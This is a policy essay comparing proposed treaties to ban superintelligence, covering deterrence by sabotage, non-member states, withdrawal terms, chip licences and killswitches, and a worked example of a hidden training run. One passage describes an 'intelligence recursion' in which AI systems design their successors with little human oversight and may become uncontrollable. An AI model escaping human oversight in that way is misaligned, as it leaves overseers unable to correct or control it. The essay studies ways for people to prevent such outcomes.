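Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could restrain the major powers without an agreement to ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project. They might start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers are already in this position, and want them to make it safer by agreeing on how they would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

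Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, needs no ratification or vote, unlike the treaties. A country that feels threatened takes on the expense and risk of acting because it gains directly from stopping its rival. Sabotage can also work much faster than sanctions. But it would only delay a project, and a government that expected attacks would have good reason to spread its chips across many sites or move them underground, which would make later attacks harder.

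The threat also has to be clear. A government needs to know which activities would provoke an attack, and its rivals need to be able to detect them. A nuclear launch is easy to recognize, but progress towards superintelligence may be gradual and happen inside a company's ordinary computers. AI Frontiers defends the strategy by pointing to an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. That would alarm even a country's allies, because the result might be impossible to control. But an outsider could easily miss the moment when a company handed most of its research over to its AI systems.

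Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and Abecassis also question whether powerful states have enough foresight to act in time. The reply in AI Frontiers is that national security officials will understand the stakes. Some surely will, but they would have to persuade a president or party leader to attack a rival over a danger that many experts dispute. If they failed, or the rival expected them to fail, the threat of attack would not deter it.

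A treaty would make sabotage a more credible threat by supplying some of what MAIM lacks. The MIRI draft defines forbidden runs in FLOP and gives governments a way to prove that they are complying. The CTB's chip register would also give the United States and China a list of targets in each other's territory. That would discourage both from breaking the agreement, but their armed forces would probably object to giving the other side such a list.

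## States that refuse to join or withdraw

The CTB's chip register can list only the chips that members declare. A government that never joins, or that withdraws, doesn't have to declare anything or admit inspectors, and it could build AI systems that members have agreed not to build.

### Why one outsider is enough

Most treaties can work even if a few states stay out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers low, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. A ban on superintelligence could not work with four such exceptions if its supporters are right about the danger. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass nuclear exchange. They expect that if only the United States and China stopped, and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the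 next country would catch up in a couple of years.

Small yearly risks from states outside the treaty add up over a long ban. Suppose ten capable states stay out, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of building a superintelligence. Over 20 years, the length of the moratorium in *A Narrow Path*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% (1 − 0.999^200). If each state's yearly chance is 1 in 100, the total chance is 87%.

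The ban makes staying out of the treaty more attractive. Once the leading companies stop, an outsider can catch up more easily and recruit engineers whose work has become illegal at home. Even a country with no AI ambitions has a reason to refuse, because if the treaty prevents a catastrophe, that country benefits without having to admit inspectors. Drafters therefore have to make membership more attractive or penalize refusal.

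### What the MIRI draft denies to outsiders

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, only members may own AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and only members may carry out the AI work that the coalition allows under supervision. Members must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development elsewhere. Because Protective Actions can target non-members as well as members, Scher and colleagues describe the ability to hold chips without provoking them as an incentive to join.

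Export denial is the mildest of these tools. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and would need the CTB's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Those chips include the main processors in modern phones and laptops, so the coalition could do much more damage to an outsider's economy than today's export controls. Smuggling would weaken the embargo. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours.

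Users in non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries, where the CTB would monitor them. This would help, for example, a hospital whose government refuses to join, but it would also remove one of that government's reasons for joining. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a possible next step.

The coalition would also find it harder to detect a secret project in a non-member country. It would have no right to inspect there, and the draft only encourages members to help look for dangerous work in such countries. It would depend heavily on intelligence from spies and satellites, and on governments' willingness to share it.

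### A treaty needs a state's consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, a state outside a treaty can accept an obligation under it only expressly and in writing. The MIRI draft's statement that "Non-Parties are denied such access" can therefore bind only the members. If Brazil did not join, for example, members could refuse to sell it chips, but Brazil would break no treaty obligation by owning chips or making its own.

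UN Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every UN member, including those that refuse to join a treaty. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, even if they had never joined the treaties on those weapons. A similar resolution could extend a training cap to the whole world, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it and would probably want something in return, such as seats on the Executive Council.

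Taiwan poses a different problem because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Under the arrangement Scher and colleagues suggest, it would follow the rules and admit inspectors without joining. But Article I would then bar it from having its own chip factories, and members would normally refuse to sell it equipment for them. The treaty would need a clause treating Taiwan as a member for these purposes, in words Beijing could accept.

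Nuclear nonproliferation has also depended on American pressure. International inspections were not enough to stop Taiwan's secret work on nuclear weapons. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of the work, and the US government made Taiwan shut down a research reactor.

### Benefits that a cheat would lose

A benefit may persuade a state to join, but it deters cheating only if the other members can take it away. In the deterrence condition given earlier, a state received *c* a month for complying, *t* for cheating undetected and *d* once punished. Suppose every member also receives a monthly benefit *b*, and the others can withhold a share *w* of it from a cheat they have caught. The condition becomes

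δ^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − d + wb).

With the earlier numbers (t = 5, c = 3, d = 1, δ = 0.9), the other states had to catch and punish a cheat within six months. Adding a benefit of 2 extends this limit to ten months if they can withhold all of it from the cheat, and to eight if they can withhold half. If they can't withhold any of it, the limit stays at six months, however large the benefit is.

The first benefits from the MAGIC laboratory would be hard to withdraw. Once chemists in a member country know the formula for a new drug, the laboratory can't take it back, and sanctions usually exempt medicines. The laboratory could more easily withhold a share of the profits from later systems. MAGIC would therefore have the least leverage over its members in its early years, before there were large profits to share.

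*A Narrow Path* offers states a place in its joint laboratory, GUARD, but only from Phase 1, so the offer can't attract or restrain any state during Phase 0. Later, GUARD could dismiss scientists from a country that cheated, but they would keep what they had learned. GUARD would have more leverage if it kept its models on its own computers and let members use them remotely, since it could then cut off a member that cheated within minutes, whereas a country with its own copy of a model could go on using it.

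Article VII of Miotti's treaty commits members to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI "globally", which would include countries that had refused to join. This is fair to poor countries that have no part in the AI race, but it gives a hesitant government no extra reason to sign.

Scholefield and colleagues review three kinds of incentive in their paper on the Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a joint research project, a share of AI resources and technology for countries that lag behind, and access to trade. They find the last two most promising. Sharing technology might also benefit the leading countries, because their companies could gain a larger share of the world market. However, the treaty provisions they recommend include none of these incentives. They also reject an exemption for an international research institute, so the treaty could not offer members a place in an exempt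 laboratory.

Technology sharing raises the same problem as the laboratories. If members gave a country chips, they would have to seize or disable them to take the benefit back, but they could easily end its access to a data centre abroad. A service that the recipient never fully controls is therefore the safest benefit to offer from an enforcer's point of view, though governments that want technological independence will probably value it less.

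### Certification through trade

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme based on trade restrictions. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would certify countries that complied with international standards. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

Members can withhold this benefit more easily than a scientific discovery, because they control access to their own markets. They would also have a reason to enforce the restrictions, since a country that ignored them could lose its own certificate. The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by banning trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

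The strength of the incentive depends on who has already joined. Suppose certified countries account for a share *m* of the world market for AI products, and trade only with one another. A country that joins gains access to *m* and loses access to 1 − *m*. If complying with the standards costs it the equivalent of a share *k* of the market, joining pays when

m > (1 + k) / 2.

With a *k* of 20%, trade alone makes joining worthwhile only once the certified countries account for more than 60% of the market. Most countries would wait until then, but after that each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The United States and China together might well bring the scheme past 60%, but if only one of them joined, the world could split into two trading blocs.

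Trade restrictions would be less effective against a government that trained a secret model for its armed forces and never sold it. Trager and colleagues designed their scheme for civilian AI. The country could still lose its certificate, which would hurt its technology companies, but only if inspectors discovered the military project. Members would also need to define an AI product. A ban on selling chatbots is simple, but a car or a drug might be designed largely with a forbidden model and show no trace of it.

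### When a member stops needing the others

An essay written by one author for a policy hackathon uses imagined scenarios to test *A Narrow Path* against China's politics. In one, regulators under political pressure begin to under-report training runs. In another, local officials shield an AI company that brings growth and prestige to their region. In the 2010s, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported industrial pollution until Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

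In the last scenario, China has less to lose by breaking the treaty as it makes more of its own chips. In the deterrence example, this raises *d*, and raising *d* from 1 to 2 halves the time available to catch a cheat. The critic objects that *A Narrow Path* doesn't deal with defection by states until Phase 1, and recommends both penalties and rewards from the start. The rewards might include senior posts at GUARD and exclusive use of models that have passed safety tests.

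The essay takes much of its evidence from domestic regulation, which may be a poor guide to how China would treat an agreement it considered vital to its security. The critic also notes that the IAEA already inspects civil nuclear sites in China, and that the United States may currently be the greater obstacle to an agreement. The argument about self-sufficiency suggests that drafters should not rely on an embargo for the full term of a long treaty, because the threat of one gives a country a strong reason to build its own chip factories. This applies to any country with strong AI and chip industries.

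### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Article XV lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms treaties. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT and 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti's treaty also provides for withdrawal. The plans for MAGIC and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty set no withdrawal terms. If a final text had none, members could not leave under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention unless the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. Even then, a member would have to give 12 months' notice.

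During those 12 months, the MIRI draft requires the departing state either to move its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of the country and place them under control approved by the Executive Council, or to make them permanently unusable. The aim is to certify that the state will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with a withdrawal clause that goes this far. After leaving, the state can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

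Some members would lose an enormous amount by withdrawing. South Korea earned about a fifth of its export revenue from chips in 2024, and it would have to give up most of the factories that make them. No Korean government would withdraw lightly, but the withdrawal clause might also discourage South Korea from joining. If it never joined, it could keep its factories, but it would struggle to buy new equipment for them and would risk an attack.

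Several details would help a state that wanted to leave in bad faith.

- The draft sets no timetable within the 12 months. A state could promise to remove its chips in the last week and then refuse. If it had to remove a quarter of them every three months, the others would know much sooner.
- The United States and China would keep their votes on the Council during the notice period. Either could therefore block decisions about its own departure.
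- The departing state has to notify only the CTB. Under the NPT, it must notify every other member and the Security Council, and explain its reasons.

A state that withdrew with its chips still in place would have broken the treaty while still a member. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention would release it from future obligations but not from responsibility for that breach, so the other members could still take countermeasures. They would have very little time, because a million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, in 12 days. Sanctions would be too slow, and using force against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power.

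A state that gave up its chips and factories would take much longer to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that if existing chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the hardware it needed. A single withdrawing state could probably do it faster with help from other states outside the treaty. Removing the hardware would still protect other states far more than the notice period does, provided someone can enforce the removal.

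### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1993, the NPT's notice period for withdrawal gave diplomats time to begin the talks that led to North Korea's 1994 deal with the United States. North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of the period left.

In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all, and claimed that it had only that one day left to wait. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid, and at later meetings the chair avoided the question by taking custody of North Korea's nameplate. An AI treaty could prevent this particular dispute by stating that the full notice period starts again if a state suspends its withdrawal and later decides to leave.

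When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, the treaty's exit clause made little practical difference. North Korea had expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and it kept the reactor and the used fuel from which it extracted plutonium. Article XV of the MIRI draft is meant to stop a departing state from keeping its chips in the same way. But it would need the state's cooperation, and North Korea had refused even to allow inspections.

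Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in October 2006, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. The resolution is good evidence that the Council can act against a treaty's former member, but it does not give the treaty's other parties that power. It also came almost four years after the withdrawal, and North Korea continued its weapons programme anyway.

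### How the missile treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw because of a Russian violation. American officials also complained that China had built a large arsenal of such missiles. China's missiles therefore helped to weaken support for the treaty, although China had never been a party to it and had not broken any commitment.

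The United States followed the exit clause of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the notice period did not prevent the treaty from ending. Sixteen days after that period ended, the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. The notice period had given the United States time to prepare as well as Russia time to return to compliance.

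The destruction of missiles under the treaty may have had a longer effect. The two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the US Army did not deploy a new launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024. Budgets and reluctant allies explain some of that delay, but the army also had to create units and equipment that it no longer had. A country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could resume development without having to rebuild them.

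### Locks, licences and chips abroad

Scher and colleagues list three stronger barriers to withdrawal that their draft does not include. One is the set of killswitches described earlier, which would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. If China announced that it was withdrawing and keeping its chips, the United States could disable them without bombing them.

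The shutdown switches would have to work against a government that physically controls the chips. If a chip kept running until it received a shutdown signal, its owner could disconnect it from outside networks or remove the switch. If either government used the switches in an unrelated crisis, it could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. A hacker who stole both sets of codes could disable the clusters of both countries. A temporary shutdown would be safer than a permanent one because governments could reverse a mistake.

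Under a licence system, new chips would contain a lock that let them run only while several states kept renewing their licences. If a country left the treaty, the others would stop renewing, and its chips would stop working when their licences expired. Cutting the chips off from the network could block a remote shutdown signal, but it would not keep licensed chips running because they would still need renewals. The longer each licence lasted, the more computing the country could do after leaving.

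| Time left on licences | Maximum computation on a million H100s | Multiple of the MIRI limit |
|---|---|---|
| **17 minutes** | 10^24 FLOP | 1 |
| **1 day** | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 86 |
| **7 days** | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 600 |
| **30 days** | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 2,600 |

Licences that lasted a few days would prevent the largest training runs without requiring constant contact between governments. If all five members of a licensing group had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips. If only three had to sign, it would take three refusals to stop a chip, but a departing state with two allies in the group could keep its chips running.

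Older chips would have no such locks unless manufacturers could add them, so for several years the licences would not cover every chip in use. The licences would also depend on chip security that can withstand tampering by a government, which does not yet exist.

Members could also move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. This would require no new technology. Iran did something similar under its 2015 nuclear deal, when it shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. That left Iran with too little to make a bomb quickly if it later abandoned the deal.

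But Iran gave up material it had little immediate use for, whereas the United States and China would be moving computers that their companies use every day. The host country would also have to be willing to seize them. Singapore might confiscate a small country's data centre, but it would hesitate to seize one that belonged to the United States. A treaty could spread each country's chips among several hosts, so that no single government had to confront the owner alone. Each host would then have valuable chips on its territory, so the treaty would need to specify what would happen to them if the host withdrew.

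## One suspected training run taken through each draft

In this invented case, a treaty is in force on 1 March 2030, and Japan has satellite images of a warehouse with a new substation and far more cooling than a warehouse needs. A technician who worked there has told Japanese officials that it holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, none of them declared. The host government knows about the site and denies it. The operator starts a training run at noon, and Japan acts at the same moment. Real investigators would rarely act so quickly, so the timings below favour the enforcers.

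The warehouse is in China in the first version, in Canada in the second, and in a country that never joined the treaty in the third. Canada stands for any ordinary member. The choice of countries is arbitrary, and the first version would end the same way if the warehouse were in the United States and China backed the complaint.

### What the site can compute

At Scher and colleagues' rate of about 10^15 useful operations per second for each chip, the site performs 10^19 and reaches the MIRI draft's limit in

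10^24 / 10^19 = 100,000 seconds, or 1.2 days.

That speed corresponds to 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's rated speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the rated speed, the run would take about 2.9 days. The table uses the faster figure.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| **10^22 FLOP** (needs approval) | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| **10^23 FLOP** (limit on further training of an older model) | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
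| **10^24 FLOP** (limit on new models) | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| **5 × 10^26 FLOP** (about the largest published estimate in 2025) | 579 days | 58 days |

A violator could also take one of the many freely available models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and train it further. The violator would then exceed the lower limit before 3 p.m. on the first day.

### Two routes through the MIRI draft

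Japan can start the Article XI dispute procedure with a complaint to the host government, or go straight to the Executive Council and request a challenge inspection under Article X. The timeline assumes that the Council approves an inspection as soon as it receives the request.

| Time | Dispute route | Direct request | FLOP so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 March, noon** | Japan notifies the host and the Council | Japan requests an inspection | 0 |
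| **2 March, noon** | | Deadline for letting inspectors in | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| **2 March, 3:47 p.m.** | Run passes the limit | Run passes the limit | 10^24 |
| **2 March, midnight** | Host must acknowledge the complaint | | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| **6 March, noon** | Host must explain; Japan turns to the Council | | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| **7 March, noon** | Deadline for letting inspectors in | | 5.2 × 10^24 |

On the dispute route, the site does five times the permitted computation, about as much as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, before anyone has to grant access to the site. The wait could be longer, because Article XI does not specify whether the five days for an explanation run from the complaint or the acknowledgement. If they run from the acknowledgement, the last deadline moves to midnight on 8 March.

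The dispute route also begins with a warning to the suspect. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site only after the Council has called for an inspection, so the operator would have at least five days to remove the servers without being searched. They would fit on eight 20-tonne lorries. Satellites might detect the lorries but not their contents. Japan would do better to request an inspection at once, which Article X allows if its information is credible.

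Even then, for inspectors to arrive before the run passed 10^24 FLOP, the Council would have less than four hours to decide, or almost two days at the slower speed. The Council's procedure has no deadline, and few governments could assess satellite images and an informant's story in an afternoon. In practice, the procedure cannot stop a run that is just over the limit.

It has a much better chance against a run at frontier scale. By 7 March, the site would have done about 1% of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips would have done about 10% and would not finish until 28 April, so inspectors would still arrive in time if the Council debated for seven weeks.

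How much the missed run matters depends on what 5 × 10^24 FLOP can produce. With 2025 algorithms, it would produce a model like many that already exist, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave such a margin. But the margin shrinks each year governments wait to sign, as algorithms improve. If algorithms had improved threefold a year for three years before the treaty took effect, the same six days of training would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 2025 efficiency.

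Japan could have gained more time by acting before the training started. Substations take months to build, and the owner breaches Article V as soon as it installs a seventeenth H100 at an undeclared site. If Japan had gone to the Council a week before the operator was ready, inspectors could have arrived before the run began.

### The warehouse is in China

China acknowledges Japan's complaint on time and explains on 6 March that the building is a cold store for frozen fish. Article XI requires China to give a clarification but not to prove it. Japan then asks the Council for an inspection, and the case stalls when China votes against it. If Japan takes the direct route instead, the case stalls on the afternoon of 1 March.

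A longer run would not change this, because China could refuse every time the Council voted, even if it voted daily throughout the 579 days of a frontier-scale run.

Japan might instead invoke a paragraph of Article V that lets members monitor how other countries gather their chips into declared facilities, including through on-site inspections, and requires "timely access to relevant facilities". The paragraph doesn't mention a Council vote. But China could reply that a fish store is not a relevant facility, or that it finished gathering its chips years ago, and only the Council could settle the dispute.

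Japan and the United States can still act unilaterally. They can keep watching the site, stop selling chips and equipment to China, and impose sanctions. Either can also take Protective Actions without a ruling if it has credible evidence that the site is working towards superintelligence. The draft presumes that aim once an unapproved run passes 10^22 FLOP, which this site could do in 17 minutes. The satellite images show cooling and the technician has described chips, but neither proves that anyone is training a model. The United States would have to find that proof itself and then decide whether to sabotage a site in a nuclear-armed country.

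A frontier-scale run would at least leave time to bargain. The United States could offer Chinese inspectors a visit to an American site of their choice in exchange for a look inside the warehouse. China might accept if the warehouse really were used to store fish.

### The warehouse is in Canada

Canada has no vote on the Council, so the inspection goes ahead if the United States and China agree. The inspectors count the chips and find a clear breach of Article V.

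Article X gives inspectors no power to switch anything off, so they cannot stop the run themselves. Article IV requires a member that discovers an illegal run to halt it, but here that member is the government that has been hiding the run. Article VII is a more promising basis for stopping it, because it requires chips to be off whenever the CTB cannot tell what they are doing. Canada could object that the article opens by referring to declared clusters and that this cluster was never declared. A final text should apply the rule to any chips inspectors find.

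If Canada still refuses, the Council can rule that it has broken the agreement, order it to give up the chips, and call for sanctions. If Canada never allowed access to the site, that would itself be a breach, and the Council could rule on it without knowing what was inside.

The case is most likely to stall earlier, while the Council is deciding. The United States might ask for a week to make its own inquiries with an ally. Each day of delay allows another 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly enough for a whole training run at the limit, and Japan has no way to force a vote. Other members could act alone, but Canada belongs to NATO, so a strike on the warehouse would risk a war with three nuclear powers.

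### The warehouse is outside the coalition

Article XI covers only complaints against members, so Japan has no one to send its notice to and no deadline starts. The Council may ask a non-member for information, but the non-member may ignore the request. The Council could also call for an inspection, but the host never agreed to admit inspectors, so the legal procedure ends there.

The coalition may act fastest in this version, because the suspect has no vote and Washington and Beijing may have no reason to protect it. Members already refuse to sell it AI chips, so they would turn to other sanctions, the UN Security Council or Protective Actions.

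Sanctions could work against a slow project. In the earlier example they took about 15 months to work, and the frontier-scale run would take 19 months. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take two months, so members would have to choose between using force and letting it finish.

### The same evidence under the other plans

Under *A Narrow Path*, the first step that nobody has authority to take is entering the warehouse against the host's wishes. The national regulator has the power to stop training runs, but in Phase 0 it answers to the government that is hiding the site. The judicial body planned for Phase 1 could hear a complaint, but the plan has no challenge inspections to supply it with evidence. If a company had instead hidden the site from an honest government, *A Narrow Path* could produce the quickest result of all the drafts, because Japan would pass its evidence to the regulator,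 which could stop the run on the first afternoon.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, it is unclear at first whether the operator has broken any rules. Scholefield and colleagues let the AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, and they allow runs above it if the developer submits to audits. If the institutes chose 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, the site would need no audit for the first 11.6 days. If they chose 10^26, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, it would need none until 25 June.

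Once the run crossed the threshold, the developer would have to give the institutes access to the model. Scholefield and colleagues list satellite monitoring and challenge inspections among the ways to check compliance, and suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections. They don't specify who could order one, so the draft doesn't show how an inspection of this run would begin. If an institute gained access and judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. For a site in China, that institute might well be Chinese, since institutes may be able to test models in depth only in their own jurisdictions. China has no official national institute, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

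Under MAGIC, Japan would have to show only that the run exceeded the cap, not that the model was dangerous. But cloud companies could not block this run, because the warehouse's operator owns the chips. The plan also gives members no right to enter the building, so Japan could do little more than accuse the host.

On the first day, Miotti's treaty allows Japan's prime minister to use the hotline between leaders and requires Japan to report its suspicions to the UN Security Council. The host might contest that duty, because the clause covers dangerous development by "an individual or group" and a ministry could claim to be neither. A separate article requires members to report any suspected non-compliance but doesn't specify to whom.

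The first missing authority is again the power to investigate on site, because members have only promised to negotiate a protocol on it. After that, enforcement depends on the Security Council. China could veto any measures against itself, and although Canada has no veto, the United States, Britain or France might use theirs on its behalf. The Security Council's binding decisions apply to every UN member, so a state that stayed out of Miotti's treaty would be in the same position as Canada and would gain very little in this respect.

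### Where each case stops

The table shows the last step that Japan or the treaty's own bodies can reach, followed by the missing clause. It leaves out sanctions and force by individual states. For *A Narrow Path*, it assumes Phase 0.

| Draft | Site in China | Site in Canada | Site in a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft** | Request to the Council. Missing: a way past the suspect's veto | Ruling and call for sanctions, if the Council acts. Missing: a deadline for the Council | Request for information. Missing: the host's consent to inspection |
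| ***A Narrow Path*** | Evidence sent to the regulator. Missing: entry without the host's agreement | Same as China | Surveillance. Missing: a body to deal with outside states |
| **Conditional AI Safety Treaty** | Surveillance. Missing: someone who can order an inspection | Same as China | Surveillance. Missing: any duty on the host |
| **MAGIC** | Accusation by another member. Missing: a right to enter | Same as China | Accusation. Missing: any duty on the host |
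| **Miotti's treaty** | Report to the Security Council, then a veto. Missing: the protocol on outside evaluators | Security Council measures, if nobody vetoes them. Missing: the same protocol | Same as Canada. Missing: the host's consent to evaluators |

Only the MIRI draft's own rules take any version of the case as far as a ruling. Every case in the China column stops before an outsider enters the building, so the severity of the penalties doesn't matter in any of them.

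### Two clauses rewritten

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council". Drafters could keep the consensus rule and turn it round:

> A challenge inspection goes ahead 12 hours after a Party requests it, unless the Executive Council decides by consensus to stop it.

China would keep its vote but could no longer block the inspection alone, because blocking it would also require American agreement. If Japan requested the inspection at noon on 1 March, the Council would have until midnight to stop it. Otherwise, China would have to admit inspectors by the end of 2 March. By then the site would have done 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would still exceed the threshold. A frontier-scale run on 100,000 chips would be less than 3% complete.

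In the Canadian version, the new clause would end the open-ended wait, because an American request for more time would no longer delay the inspection. The clause would change nothing for a non-member.

Simply excluding the accused from the vote would do less for Japan, which would then get its inspection only if Washington wanted one.

The new clause would let any member force a search in the United States or China unless the two agreed to stop it, so a government acting in bad faith could use up the year's 20 inspections on harmless buildings. Requiring two members to make the request together would reduce that risk. China could still refuse to admit inspectors and then veto a ruling on its refusal, but refusing would breach the agreement, while using its present veto does not.

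In Miotti's treaty, the clause to change is the promise in Article V to negotiate a protocol on independent evaluators. It could read:

> Each State Party shall admit independent evaluators to any site within its borders within 48 hours of a request by three other State Parties.

This version involves no vote, so no state can use a veto. If Japan found two partners by noon on 1 March, the evaluators would be due inside the site by noon on 3 March, when it would have done 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty has no agency to supply evaluators, but the UN Secretary-General, its depositary, could keep a list of qualified people, like the existing list for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. The Secretary-General used that mechanism in Syria in 2013.

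With the new clause, the case against China would proceed to a count of the chips by people employed by neither side. That count would give other governments much stronger evidence than a photograph and one technician's word, and they could then cut off trade or suspend the treaty. The treaty's own procedure would end at Article XII, which requires the parties to consult each other but sets no deadline.
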